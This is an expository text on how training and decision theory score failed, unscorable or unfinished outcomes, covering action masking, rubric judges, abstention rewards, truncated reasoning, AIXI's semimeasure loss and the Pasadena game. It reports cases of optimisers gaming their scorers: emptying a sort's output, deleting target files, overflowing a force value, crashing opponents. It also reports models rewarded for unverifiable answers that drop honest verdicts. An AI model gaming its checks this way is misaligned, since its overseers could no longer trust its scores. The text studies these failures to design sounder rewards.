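Games often allow different moves in different positions, but a learning program usually chooses from one fixed list. If it picks an illegal move, there is no result to reward. The programmer can let the move do nothing and apply a penalty, or use a **mask**, which prevents the program from choosing illegal moves.

A policy network gives every action a number and converts the numbers into probabilities. The mask replaces the number for a forbidden action with a value such as −100,000,000, which makes its probability practically zero. If four actions each have a probability of 25% and the mask rules out one, the other three each rise to about 33%.

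Huang and Ontañón (2020), in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, compared the two methods on a simple strategy game in which the agent earned points for harvesting resources. To give an order, the agent first had to select a unit by its location on the map. Usually only two locations held a unit it could command, so a random choice was valid 12.5% of the time on the smallest map and 0.35% of the time on the largest. They tried penalties of 0, 0.01, 0.1 and 1, with four training runs for each. The average scores at the end of training were:

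| Map | Best result with a penalty | Penalty of 1 | Mask | Mask in training, removed for the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 40.0 | 0.0 | 40.0 | 33.5 |
| 10 × 10 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 40.0 | 25.9 |
| 16 × 16 | 1.0 | 0.25 | 40.0 | 17.3 |
| 24 × 24 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 40.0 | 17.4 |

Penalizing invalid actions worked only on the smallest map, and only when the penalty was small. With a penalty of 1, the agents on that map stopped selecting invalid units but also harvested nothing. On the larger maps, nearly every action an untrained agent tried was invalid, so it rarely found the ones that earned a reward.

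The last column shows that agents don't learn to avoid masked actions, because those actions never affect training. When Huang and Ontañón removed the mask on the 16 × 16 map, the agents selected an invalid unit about 165 times per episode, out of at most 200 steps. They still did much better than agents trained with penalties, but a designer who uses a mask has to keep it after training. Masking is now common enough that the Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Basics* lists a tutorial on it.

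### When a failed evaluation looks like success

An optimiser may also find inputs on which the scoring code itself fails. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018), in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, collected cases from researchers who evolve programs by copying them with random changes and keeping the ones that score best. In several of them, the best scores came from outputs that the scoring code couldn't properly evaluate:

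- A system for repairing a faulty sorting program made it always return an empty list. The tests checked that no items were out of order, which is vacuously true of an empty list.
- Programs earned points for output close to a target stored in files. One of them deleted the files, and the scoring code then gave perfect marks to it and to its competitors.
- A controller for stopping aircraft on a ship braked so hard that the simulated force became too large for the computer to store and rolled over to zero. The code scored this as a perfectly gentle landing.
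- In a tic-tac-toe tournament on an unlimited board, one player made a move extremely far away. Its opponents tried to store a board big enough to include the move, ran out of memory and forfeited.

The first three systems were minimising something bad, such as disorder, error or force. Zero is the best possible value of such a measure, so a default of zero gives a failed evaluation the best score. If the score counts successes, the same default gives a failed evaluation the worst score. The tournament's default was sensible for the player that crashed, because a program that can't move should lose, but it also rewarded players for making their opponents crash.

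### Answers that no checker can score

Much of the training of language models now uses tasks with checkable answers. For example, a program compares a final number with the correct one or runs tests on code. GRPO, a widely used training method, samples a group of answers to the same question and calculates each answer's **advantage** by subtracting the group's average reward from that answer's reward. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

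The sign effect disappears in this setting. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) notes that a constant added to every answer's reward raises the average by the same amount, so it cancels. A reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else therefore trains the model in the same way as 0 and −1. The reward for an unscorable answer needs to be sensible relative to the rewards for right and wrong answers, but its distance from zero doesn't matter.

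In one experiment, a model could give a number or write "I don't know". It lost points for a wrong number and scored 0 for "I don't know", and an answer that the program couldn't parse counted as wrong. If unparseable answers had also scored 0, an unsure model could have avoided the penalty by writing gibberish. *VeriCUA* (2026) is stricter with a model that judges whether software agents completed their tasks. The judge may gather more evidence before giving a verdict, but it receives the lowest reward on the scale if it never gives one. This discourages endless checking, but a judge about to run out of checks loses nothing by guessing.

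Some answers are readable but impossible to confirm. For example, tests can show that a program has a bug, but not that it has none. Bottman and Oblomkov trained models to call a program either "correct" or "buggy", and to support "buggy" with an input on which the program fails. "Correct" earned b = 0.3 without any check, and a valid failing input earned r. On a buggy program, a model whose failing inputs are valid with probability p earns pr on average for answering "buggy" and b for answering "correct", so it should answer honestly if pr is greater than b. One of their models had p = 0.735, so r had to be more than 0.3/0.735, or about 0.41.

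They tested this rule in seven settings, including logic puzzles, arithmetic and code. They defined honesty as having collapsed when the model gave the honest verdict at most 20% of the time, and this happened in no run with pr above b. Some runs slightly below the threshold also stayed honest, because training raised p quickly enough. But a very high r caused the opposite error. When pr was three times b, the two code models recognised only 45% and 52% of the correct programs and called most of the other correct ones buggy.

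### Criteria that do not apply

Requests for essays or medical advice often have no single correct answer, so a judge, usually another language model, scores each response against a list of criteria called a rubric. Some criteria may not apply, such as "Explains the side effects of the drug it recommends" when the response recommends no drug.

The judge's instructions in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) require true or false for every criterion, with no option for "not applicable". A criterion counts as true only if the response meets all its requirements, so a literal judge would mark this one false and the response would lose points. But a designer could have written a negative criterion, "recommends a drug without explaining its side effects", which deducts points when true. The judge would mark that false too, and the response would lose nothing. The result depends on the wording,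 as it did in negative free logic.

*Rubrics Beyond Evaluation* (2026) averages each criterion over the responses that have a valid score for it, including scores of 0, and drops the criterion if no response has one. Dropping a criterion is equivalent to giving it a default score equal to the average of the remaining criteria. For example, if two of three equally weighted criteria score 0.9 and 0.5 and the third is dropped, the average is 0.7, the same as if the third had scored 0.7. If a system drops criteria separately for each response, a model can raise a response's average by making its weakest criterion inapplicable.

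*MetaRubric* (2026) gives each criterion a reference value b, which records whether the criterion counts as fulfilled when the thing the judge looks for is absent. For "cites a source", b is 0. For "does not invent a source", b is 1, because a response with no invented source has complied. With w for a criterion's weight and ρ for how far the response fulfils it, the score before later adjustments is

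Σ w(ρ − b) / Σ w(1 − b).

If a rubric has two requirements and three prohibitions, all of weight 1, an empty response fulfils the three prohibitions, so a simple average would give it 3/5. The formula gives it 0, because every ρ equals its b. A response that fulfils all five criteria scores (5 − 3)/(5 − 3) = 1. A response can lose points by breaking a prohibition but can't earn any just by leaving things out. This would have prevented the empty list from earning a reward in the sorting case.

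### The price of "I don't know"

A model that answers "I don't know" is neither right nor wrong, so the designer has to choose a score for abstaining. Let a correct answer score 1, a wrong one −λ and an abstention a. A model that is right with probability p expects p − λ(1 − p) from answering, so it should answer only if

p > (a + λ)/(1 + λ).

| Wrong answer | Abstention | Answer only if p is above |
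|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% |
| −1 | 0 | 50% |
| −3 | 0 | 75% |
| −9 | 0 | 90% |
| 0 | 0.3 | 30% |
| −1 | 0.2 | 60% |

In the first row, a guess never scores lower than an abstention and sometimes scores higher. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) argues that this kind of scoring teaches models to state falsehoods confidently. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks it examined scored answers this way, with no credit for "I don't know".

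The scores 1, 0 and −1 make a large difference in practice. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, trained Llama 3.1 8B, an openly available model, once with these scores and once with −1 for both wrong answers and abstentions. Averaged over four sets of factual questions, without access to a search tool, the results were:

| Score for abstaining | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
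| −1 | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
| 0 | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |

The model trained with the second rule gave about a third as many wrong answers, but also fewer correct ones. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm a wrong answer does, which λ should reflect.

*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) and *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) both treat the abstention reward *a* as a number to tune, and the second also lets a model abstain partway through its reasoning. *TIAR* (2026) argues against a fixed 50% threshold and makes *a* depend on how often the model solves the question. It falls from 1 for questions the model never solves to −1 for questions it always solves, and is 0 for questions it solves half the time. An attempt at those questions also has an expected reward of 0, so the threshold is still 50%. The change only widens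 the gap between the two rewards on other questions.

Any fixed set of scores builds in one attitude to risk, but a doctor and a quiz player need different ones. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* proposes stating the confidence threshold and the penalty for wrong answers in each question. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) trains models to follow such instructions, and reports that an earlier attempt did not make models behave differently at different thresholds.

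Some questions have no correct answer, for instance because they leave out a necessary fact. *Abstain-R1* (2026) uses a separate set of such questions. On these, a model earns 0.3 for "I don't know", 1 if it also correctly explains what is missing, and 0 for anything else. The designers can reward abstention generously here because they know that any answer would be wrong.

The threshold formula describes what an ideal agent would do, but a model in training may behave differently. Bottman and Oblomkov trained a small model on school arithmetic problems, with a score of 0 for abstaining. The model was initially right 70.1% of the time when it answered, so the break-even penalty for a wrong answer was 0.701/0.299 = 2.34. With a quarter of this penalty, it kept answering nearly every problem. With four times the penalty, it should have answered only problems it could solve more than 90% of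 the time, but it abstained on at least 99% of all problems, including every problem it had solved in all eight attempts before training.

*Abstention as an Action* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) explains how such a collapse can happen. The same parameters control whether the model answers easy and hard questions, so penalties on hard questions make it less likely to answer any question. If P is the probability of answering, the reward's effect on the decision to answer contains the factor P(1 − P), which is 0.25 when P is 0.5 and about 0.001 when P is 0.001. Once the model has almost stopped answering, rewards for easy questions hardly affect it. Designers usually add a term that keeps a model close to its original behavior, but that term contains the same factor, so it weakens too.

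They tested this on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, with a mix of questions chosen so that answering all of them would lose points overall. They tracked 500 questions the model could answer. Within ten training steps, its median probability of answering them fell from 1 to less than 0.01, although it was still right at least 94% of the time when forced to answer. When they removed the reward signal from only the hard questions, the probability stayed at 1. A larger model collapsed in the same way and began to recover only after more than 6,000 steps.

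Standard GRPO can also remove the effect of the penalty's size, because it divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose a group contains four abstentions, which score 0, and one wrong answer. With a penalty of 9, the average reward is −1.8 and the standard deviation is 3.6, so the wrong answer's advantage is (−9 + 1.8)/3.6 = −2. With a penalty of 1, the advantage is (−1 + 0.2)/0.4, which is also −2. A lone correct answer gets +2. When answers are this rare, the model therefore learns as if the penalty were 1, which gives a confidence threshold for answering of 50% even if the designer chose the penalty to set it at 90%.

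Che and colleagues' repair is to remove the option of abstaining during training. The model has to answer every question, and the system produces a confidence c alongside the answer. After training, the software withholds answers whose confidence is below the chosen threshold. With Y equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the training score is

2Y + 1 − (Y − c)².

The last part rewards accurate confidence, but by itself it could also reward deliberate wrong answers. Without the term 2Y, a model that is right 40% of the time and reports 0.4 would average 1 − 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.76, while one that deliberately answers wrongly and reports 0 would get 1. Adding 2Y raises the first score to 1.56 and leaves the second at 1. This method raised the small model's share of questions answered from 47% to about 80%, and its accuracy from 43% to 69%. A separate component read the confidence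 from the model's internal state, so these results don't show that a model can learn to state its confidence in words.

### Repairs for unfinished answers

Reasoning models often write thousands of words before they answer, and the training software cuts them off at a fixed length. A cut-off response contains no final answer to check, and researchers have tried several ways to score it. Suppose a group has two correct answers that score 1, two wrong ones that score 0, and one cut-off response. Using GRPO without the division by the standard deviation, the treatments compare as follows:

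| Treatment of the cut-off response | Its reward | Group average | Its advantage | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count it as wrong | 0 | 0.4 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Penalise it | −1 | 0.2 | −1.2 | −0.2 |
| Exclude it | none | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Estimate a 70% chance that it would have been correct | 0.7 | 0.54 | +0.16 | −0.54 |

Counting a response as wrong when it exceeds the length limit pushes models toward short answers. *PAEC* (2026) calls this an implicit selection pressure, and reports that one model ran over the limit about a tenth of the time at first but adapted during training. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) shows that this adaptation can be mistaken for better reasoning. At the start of training, a limit of about 8,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) cut off about 40% of responses. Overall accuracy rose from the beginning,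 but for the first 100 steps the gain came from finishing more often, while accuracy on finished responses fell sharply.

Penalizing cut-off responses adds to the pressure to keep responses short and may punish sound reasoning just for being long. *DAPO* (2025) found that excluding cut-off responses made training more stable and improved results. It also proposed adding a length-based penalty to the correctness reward.

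Exclusion seems to help most when the limit is short. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) reports that exclusion stabilised training at limits of 8,000 and 16,000 tokens, but that at 32,000 a model trained without it did better and wrote more concisely. *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025) found clear benefits at 8,000 tokens, but longer responses at 20,000. This is likely because a short limit interrupts many good answers, whereas a response that reaches a long limit is more often stuck. In the table, exclusion also makes a cut-off response better than a wrong one, which encourages a model that can't solve a problem to keep writing.

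A designer can instead remove most of the cut-offs by raising the limit, which takes more computing time. As with a mask, the unwanted case then rarely occurs in training, so the model learns little about avoiding it. If users later run the model with a shorter limit, it may fail to finish.

Estimating the missing value treats a response the way current practice treats a robot interrupted by a time limit. This makes sense for an unfinished response, because the model could have continued and would then have been right with some probability. It doesn't make sense for an unreadable final answer or a criterion that doesn't apply, because no further evidence would reveal a true score. The estimate also has to be accurate for responses the model learns to produce during training. If it is too high for some kind of unfinished response, training will make the model produce more responses of that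 kind.

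## Histories that stop and expectations that do not exist

In the theory of idealised agents, a harder case than the cut-off answer arises when the agent's own hypothesis about the world stops partway through a history. A utility function defined only on complete histories assigns no value to the partial history that the hypothesis describes. A separate problem can occur even when every history has a utility, because the average or expectation needed to rank the agent's options may not exist.

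### Hypotheses that stop predicting

AIXI is an idealised reinforcement-learning agent that Hutter introduced in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000). It treats every program that could generate its observations and rewards as a hypothesis about its environment. Each program has weight 2⁻ᴷ, where K is the length in bits of its shortest description, so simpler programs count for more. AIXI discards programs that conflict with what it has observed and chooses actions that maximise its expected discounted reward under the rest. No computer could run it, but theorists use it to study what very capable agents would do.

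Some of these programs print a few observations and then halt, or run forever without printing another. Suppose programs with half of the remaining weight print 0 next, programs with a quarter of it print 1, and programs with the other quarter never print anything more. AIXI's probabilities for the next observation are then 0.5 and 0.25, which add up to only 0.75.

A function that permits such shortfalls is a **semimeasure**. It gives each finite sequence x a number ν(x), the probability that the full sequence begins with x, and requires only that

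ν(x) ≥ Σ ν(xa),

where the sum runs over every symbol a that could come next. An ordinary probability distribution would have "=" in place of "≥". The shortfall at x is the **semimeasure loss**,

L(x) = ν(x) − Σ ν(xa).

If the sequence so far has probability 1, the loss in the example is 0.25.

Hutter couldn't delete the programs that stop producing output, because no algorithm can identify them all. The most common repair, Solomonoff normalisation, leaves out their probability at each step and scales the remaining probabilities up to sum to 1, which gives 2/3 and 1/3 here. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) examines two alternatives that keep the missing probability and interpret it either as the chance that the agent dies or as ignorance about what happens next.

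### The loss as a chance of death

On the death reading, a quarter of the probability in the example belongs to a history that ends now, so the designer has to extend the utility function to finite histories. For an agent that collects rewards, the usual choice is the discounted sum of rewards received before the end.

An older definition of AIXI's value function counts only rewards in histories that never end. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) illustrates the problem with a choice between two actions. The first gives a reward of 1, and the world ends immediately afterwards. The second gives a tiny reward, say 0.01, and the world continues forever without further rewards. The older definition values the first action at 0, so the agent chooses the second. The newer definition counts every reward the agent receives, so the agent chooses the first.

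Counting only the rewards before death is equivalent to assigning a reward of 0 to every step after it. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) proves this by adding an absorbing state with zero reward and giving it the missing probability, which leaves the value of every policy unchanged. The zero is a default value even if nobody writes it down.

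The sign of the other rewards then matters in the same way as in ordinary training. An agent that knows its environment avoids certain death if its rewards are positive and chooses it if they are negative. Martin and colleagues suggest using this as a safety mechanism, because an agent with negative rewards would destroy itself once it became competent enough to do so. They add that such an agent would pose its own risk, and that it would be hard to give it a reasonably safe way to destroy itself.

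Another problem for an agent that has to learn about its environment is that it only ever observes its own survival. Suppose it starts with two equally likely hypotheses that make the same predictions, except that one includes a 10% risk of death at every step. Each step the agent survives multiplies the odds of the dangerous hypothesis by 0.9, so after 22 steps it considers the safe one about ten times as likely. If the danger is real, no later observation can correct this, since a dead agent observes nothing. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of the risk along the path it follows tends to zero, whatever the true risk. The score for death then has less and less influence on what AIXI does along that path.

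AIXI may still believe that other paths are deadly. If stepping off a cliff is the only danger and AIXI never does it, the hypotheses that the cliff is deadly and that it is harmless predict AIXI's observations equally well, so AIXI continues to treat the cliff as possibly deadly.

### The loss as ignorance

The alternative is to assume that when a program stops producing output, the world continues but the program no longer predicts it. In the example, the probability that the next observation is 0 could then be anything from 0.5 to 0.75, depending on how the missing 0.25 is divided between 0 and 1. The semimeasure represents the set of all probability distributions that give every event at least as much probability as the semimeasure does.

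Wyeth and Hutter evaluate a policy with the **Choquet integral**, a generalisation of expected value to probabilities that don't add up. For a utility function u that is never negative, it is

∫₀^∞ ν(u ≥ b) db,

where ν(u ≥ b) is the probability that the semimeasure guarantees to histories with a utility of at least b. For bounded utilities, this equals the lowest expected utility under any compatible distribution. It applies the worst-value rule to the missing probability and ordinary averaging to the rest.

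A ticket that pays 1 if the next observation is 0 is therefore worth 0.5, and a ticket that pays 1 if the next observation is 1 is worth 0.25. Someone who holds both is certain to receive 1, so the pair is worth 1, more than the 0.75 that the tickets are worth separately. The values differ because each ticket has a different worst case, and the two can't happen together.

The same integral equals an ordinary expectation in which each finite history gets the utility of its worst possible continuation. Both readings therefore assign default values to finite histories. The designer can choose these values freely on the death reading, but the utilities of infinite histories determine them on the ignorance reading.

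Suppose a robot's utility is 1 if a vase is still intact after 100 days and 0 otherwise, and a hypothesis stops on day 60 with the vase intact. In the worst continuation, the vase breaks, so the ignorance reading gives this history 0. On the death reading, a designer could give it 1, on the grounds that a dead robot can't break anything. If the goal is instead to deliver a parcel within 100 days and the robot delivers it on day 20, the ignorance reading gives 1, because no continuation can undo the delivery.

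### The perilous environment

Wyeth and Hutter's "perilous" environment makes the two readings easy to compare. At each step the agent chooses action 1 or action 2, and the reward equals the number of the action. Action 1 is safe, but action 2 has a 50% chance of ending the history before the agent receives the reward. The discount factor for step t is 2⁻ᵗ, so the first reward is multiplied by 1/2, the second by 1/4, and so on.

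An agent that always chooses action 1 gets

1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1.

An agent that always chooses action 2 receives its t-th reward with probability 2⁻ᵗ. If nothing follows the end of a history, its expected total is

2 · (1/2 · 1/2 + 1/4 · 1/4 + 1/8 · 1/8 + …) = 2 · 1/3 = 2/3.

On the death reading, the safe policy is better.

On the ignorance reading, the agent assumes that the rewards continue at the lowest possible level, which is 1 because the only possible rewards are 1 and 2. After n rewards of 2, the agent has collected 2 − 2 · 2⁻ⁿ, and an endless run of 1s adds 2⁻ⁿ:

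| Rewards before the history stops | Probability | Collected so far | Worst continuation adds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1/4 | 1 | 1/2 | 3/2 |
| 2 | 1/8 | 3/2 | 1/4 | 7/4 |
| 3 | 1/16 | 7/4 | 1/8 | 15/8 |
| n | 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾ | 2 − 2 · 2⁻ⁿ | 2⁻ⁿ | 2 − 2⁻ⁿ |

The Choquet value of the risky policy is the average of the totals:

Σ 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾ (2 − 2⁻ⁿ) = 2 − ½ Σ 4⁻ⁿ = 2 − ½ · 4/3 = 4/3.

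The safe policy never loses any probability, so its value is still 1, but the agent now prefers the risky policy. Although the rule is pessimistic, it makes the agent bolder here because the worst case it assumes is better than death.

The result depends on which rewards the designer lists as possible. If m is the lowest reward on the list, the same calculation gives the risky policy a value of 2/3 + 2m/3, so the risky policy beats the safe one only when m is above 1/2. Adding 0 to the list therefore reverses the agent's choice, even if no action in the environment gives a reward of 0.

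When 0 is on the list of possible rewards, the risky policy is worth 2/3 on both readings. Wyeth and Hutter prove more generally that if no reward is negative and 0 is a possible reward, the Choquet integral of the discounted rewards equals the standard value function. In that case, the worst possible continuation is an endless run of zeros, which is what the death reading assumes.

The readings also respond differently when a designer subtracts the same number from every reward:

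| Rewards for actions 1 and 2 | Death: safe policy | Death: risky policy | Ignorance: safe policy | Ignorance: risky policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 2/3 | 1 | 4/3 |
| 0 and 1 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| −2 and −1 | −2 | −1/3 | −2 | −5/3 |

Under the ignorance reading, the risky policy is better by 1/3 in every row, because the worst continuation shifts along with the other rewards. The default stays at 0 under the death reading, so the shift changes both the size of the gap and which policy is better. The ignorance reading therefore removes the effect that makes agents with negative rewards seek death.

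### What an idealised agent could compute

The ignorance reading also has a computability advantage, which surprised Wyeth and Hutter. A number is lower semicomputable if a program can print a rising series of estimates that converges to it, even if nobody can tell how close the latest estimate is. Wyeth and Hutter prove that if the utility function is lower semicomputable, so are the Choquet value of the best policy and that of any lower semicomputable policy.

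The reason is that running the hypotheses for longer never lowers the estimate, since a program that hasn't printed its next symbol already counts as the worst case. By contrast, under the death reading with negative rewards, a program that turns out to continue may add another penalty, so the estimate can fall, and the value is not lower semicomputable in general.

The older value function, which counts only endless histories, is harder still to approximate because it depends on which programs run forever. Leike and Hutter show that, for some choices of programming language, no program can approximate the decisions of even a nearly optimal version of AIXI with this value function, however long the program runs. With the newer function, some nearly optimal version can be approximated. They consider nearly optimal agents because an exactly optimal one would have to recognize when two actions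 have equal value, and two values can match in every digit computed so far and still differ.

These results don't settle which reading a designer should use. In *AIXI with general utility functions*, a post about the paper, Wyeth writes that nobody has sufficiently justified the death interpretation. A program may stop producing output at a point unrelated to the agent's destruction, and AIXI could also expect its body to be destroyed while observations of some kind continue. Wyeth and Hutter acknowledge that ignorance alone doesn't justify assuming the worst, and they suggest looking for a better-justified normalisation instead. Other researchers accept the pessimism because they want guarantees. The agents in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) also plan by the lowest expectation over a set of models, with a constant added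 to each model's result.

### Averages that never settle

A complete history can also lack a score. In Hutter's sequence of good and bad days, the runs double in length, so the average reward swings between 1/3 and 2/3 forever and has no limit. One repair is to use the **lower limit**, the largest number such that the average eventually stays above every smaller number. It always exists when rewards are bounded, and here it is 1/3.

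An agent that maximises the lower limit would prefer a steady 0.4 a day to Hutter's sequence, whereas one that maximises the upper limit, 2/3, would prefer the sequence. The lower limit suits a designer who wants a lasting level of performance, but, like any long-run average, it is unaffected by what happens in any finite period. For example, a robot that breaks every parcel for a thousand years and then delivers perfectly forever gets a perfect score.

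Discounting avoids both problems. With bounded rewards and a discount factor γ below 1, the sum always converges, and early days count. But the designer has to choose γ, which can affect which policy scores highest. If the weights add up to 1, Hutter's sequence scores about 0.62 with γ = 0.5 and about 0.52 with γ = 0.9. An agent offered a constant reward of 0.55 instead would accept it only in the second case.

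The choice of γ also fixes how far ahead the agent plans. At γ = 0.95, the next 14 steps carry more than half of the total weight, and Hutter points out that such an agent won't plan more than about 10 to 20 steps ahead. That is enough for tic-tac-toe but not for every task. He considers weights that fall more slowly, such as 1/(k(k + 1)) for step k. At step k, half of the remaining weight lies within the next k steps, so the agent plans further ahead as it ages, but this doesn't make it revise its earlier plans.

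The long-run average can converge even when the discounted value of the remaining future does not. If one good day is followed by two bad, three good, four bad and so on, the long-run average converges to 1/2. But with a fixed γ, the discounted value is almost 1 at the start of a long good run and almost 0 at the start of a long bad run. Hutter proves that if both quantities converge, they converge to the same number, whatever the discount weights. The choice between them therefore affects the eventual level of performance only when at least one of them fails to converge.

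### The Pasadena game

Expected values can fail to exist even when every outcome has a finite utility. Nover and Hájek (2004), in *Vexing expectations*, introduced the Pasadena game to show this. Someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. If that happens on toss n, the player receives 2ⁿ/n dollars when n is odd and pays 2ⁿ/n dollars when n is even. Nover and Hájek treat a dollar as one unit of utility.

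| First heads on toss | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 | 1/32 |
| Payoff | 2 | −2 | 8/3 | −4 | 32/5 |
| Probability × payoff | 1 | −1/2 | 1/3 | −1/4 | 1/5 |

Adding the last row from left to right gives 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + …, which converges to the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69. But the same terms add up to about 0.35 if each positive term is followed by two negative ones. Other orders can give any total, including plus or minus infinity. The order of the columns isn't part of the game, so the game has no expected value.

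The Altadena game is clearly better than the Pasadena game because every payoff is one dollar higher. But its expected value doesn't exist either, so a rule that compares expected values doesn't rank the two. Assuming the worst doesn't help, since the lowest total over all orders of summation is minus infinity for both. An agent could compare the games toss by toss, because the difference is always exactly one dollar, but this method doesn't determine whether to play the Pasadena game or take a dollar.

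Mark Colyvan argued that the question of whether to play is ill-posed. Hájek and Nover (2006) reply in *Perplexing expectations* that the question is a proper one, but that current decision theory does not answer it.

An agent can't avoid the problem just by refusing to play the Pasadena game. Any plan with a nonzero chance of leading to the game also has no expected value, as Wilkinson explains in *The unexpected value of the future*. A one-in-a-billion chance is enough, just as a small chance of a snowed-in day was enough to leave the robot's mountain route without a score. Wilkinson considers whether this already affects views that rank actions by the expected total value of humanity's future. He doubts that the mere possibility of someone playing the game is a convincing reason to think so. He finds a different reason more persuasive, which is that under a plausible model of life in the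 distant future, the distribution of total value also has no expected value.

### Weak expectations

Easwaran (2008), in *Strong and weak expectations*, proposes valuing the game by the number its average payoff converges to, in a weak sense, over many plays. A game has the **weak expectation** μ if, for any δ > 0, the probability that the average of n plays differs from μ by at least δ tends to 0 as n grows. The Pasadena game has a weak expectation of about 0.69 and the Altadena game one of about 1.69, so the Altadena game ranks higher. When an ordinary expectation exists, the weak expectation equals it.

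The average is very likely to be near 0.69 after any given large number of plays, but it doesn't converge in the usual, stronger sense. With probability 1, someone who kept playing would eventually see it rise above and fall below any level. Relying on the weak expectation therefore means ignoring very improbable outcomes.

Sprenger and Heesen, in *The Bounded Strength of Weak Expectations*, object that this permission is too broad. An agent that may ignore any sufficiently improbable set of outcomes could ignore only the worst ones, which would limit the losses but not the gains and make the game infinitely good. The agent could also make the game infinitely bad by ignoring only the best outcomes. Ignoring both evenly would avoid this, but nothing in the game requires it.

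Results about many plays may also not apply to a single play. Alexander (2011) uses a modified Pasadena game in *Expectations and choiceworthiness* to argue that a weak expectation can be a very poor guide to the value of a single play. An agent that makes an irreversible choice once has no later plays to average out its losses.

Some games don't even have a weak expectation. In the Agnesi game, the payoff v can be any real number, with probability density 1/(π(1 + v²)). The average of a million plays has exactly the same distribution as one play, so repeating the game doesn't bring the average any closer to 0, the price that the curve's symmetry suggests.

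### Unbounded utilities

A designer can't easily exclude invented gambles like the Pasadena game when the agent considers every computable environment. De Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, assumes an agent that gives every computable environment a nonzero probability and has a computable utility function that depends on what it perceives. He proves that if the utility has no upper limit, the expected utility of every policy is either infinite or undefined. If the utility has no lower limit either, every expected utility is undefined.

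The proof compares how fast probabilities shrink with how fast utilities can grow. If the weight of a program halves with each extra bit, a 300-bit program has a weight of roughly 10⁻⁹⁰. But a program that short can describe an environment with a utility of 10 to the power of 10¹⁰⁰, so that environment alone contributes far more than 1 to the expected utility. Longer programs can describe utilities that outgrow any computable function, whereas the probabilities have a computable lower bound. The sum therefore contains infinitely many terms of at least 1, so it can't converge.

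More evidence wouldn't help the agent. For any history of observations, de Blanc constructs environments that match it fully and later produce enormous utilities.

De Blanc lists several ways to avoid the problem. The utility could depend on something other than perceptions, in which case his theorem doesn't apply. The agent could consider fewer environments. The utility function could be uncomputable, and he gives an example that is unbounded but still has finite expectations. The simplest fix is to bound the utility. His earlier paper, *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007), shows that in a similar setting a computable utility function has convergent expectations if and only if it is bounded. Standard AIXI's utility is already bounded, because its rewards lie between 0 and 1 and its discount weights have a finite sum.

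According to a comment on the LessWrong post *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities*, the problem lies in the combination of utilities and probabilities, and unbounded utilities are harmless if extreme outcomes are improbable enough. This is mathematically correct, but it helps little with an agent like AIXI, whose probabilities shrink too slowly for any unbounded computable utility.

A bound makes every expectation exist, but it also helps determine what the expectation is. Suppose an agent replaces any Pasadena payoff outside a chosen range with the nearest end of the range:

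| Lowest utility | Highest utility | Expected value of the Pasadena game |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 4 | 0.67 |
| −4 | 100 | 1.02 |
| −100 | 4 | 0.33 |

An agent offered 0.80 in place of the game would refuse in the middle row and accept in the other two. A hard cap can also weaken the toss-by-toss comparison, because it makes the Altadena game no better than the Pasadena game on tosses where both payoffs exceed the cap.

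Sprenger and Heesen accept that agents with different bounds on their utility may price a single play differently. But they prove that if these agents' utilities always increase with money, their prices for the average payoff all approach Easwaran's weak expectation as the number of plays grows. Bounded utility thus gives the weak expectation a role that doesn't depend on ignoring improbable outcomes, though only for repeated games.

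### A value for every history but no best policy

Even if every history has a bounded utility and every policy has an expected utility, there may be no optimal policy. Wyeth and Hutter give an example in which an agent can wait or press a button at each step. The first press, at step t, earns an undiscounted reward of 1 − 1/t, and nothing else earns anything. Pressing later always earns more, with 1/2 at step 2 and 0.99 at step 100, but never pressing earns 0.

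Whatever step the agent chooses to press at, pressing one step later would be better, so no policy is best. An agent that always waits for this reason never presses and earns 0, the worst possible result. Hutter summarizes the same example by saying that immortal agents are lazy.

As the press comes later, the history agrees with the endless wait for longer and its utility approaches 1, but the endless wait itself has a utility of 0. Wyeth and Hutter rule out such a drop by requiring the utility function to be continuous, which means that the utilities of two histories must approach each other as the histories agree for longer. They prove that a continuous utility function always has an optimal policy in their setting, where the agent has finitely many actions and possible observations at each step.

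Long-run averages can drop in the same way, as *Geometry of Policy Improvement* (2017) notes. Suppose a robot without a memory can't tell two rooms apart, and presses a button with the same probability p at every step. It starts in room A, which earns nothing, and one press takes it to room B, which earns 1 per step. Two presses in a row in room B take it back to room A. Its long-run average is (1 + p)/(1 + 2p), which is 0.92 for p = 0.1 and 0.99 for p = 0.01. The average keeps rising as p shrinks towards 0, but at p = 0 the robot never leaves room A and earns nothing.

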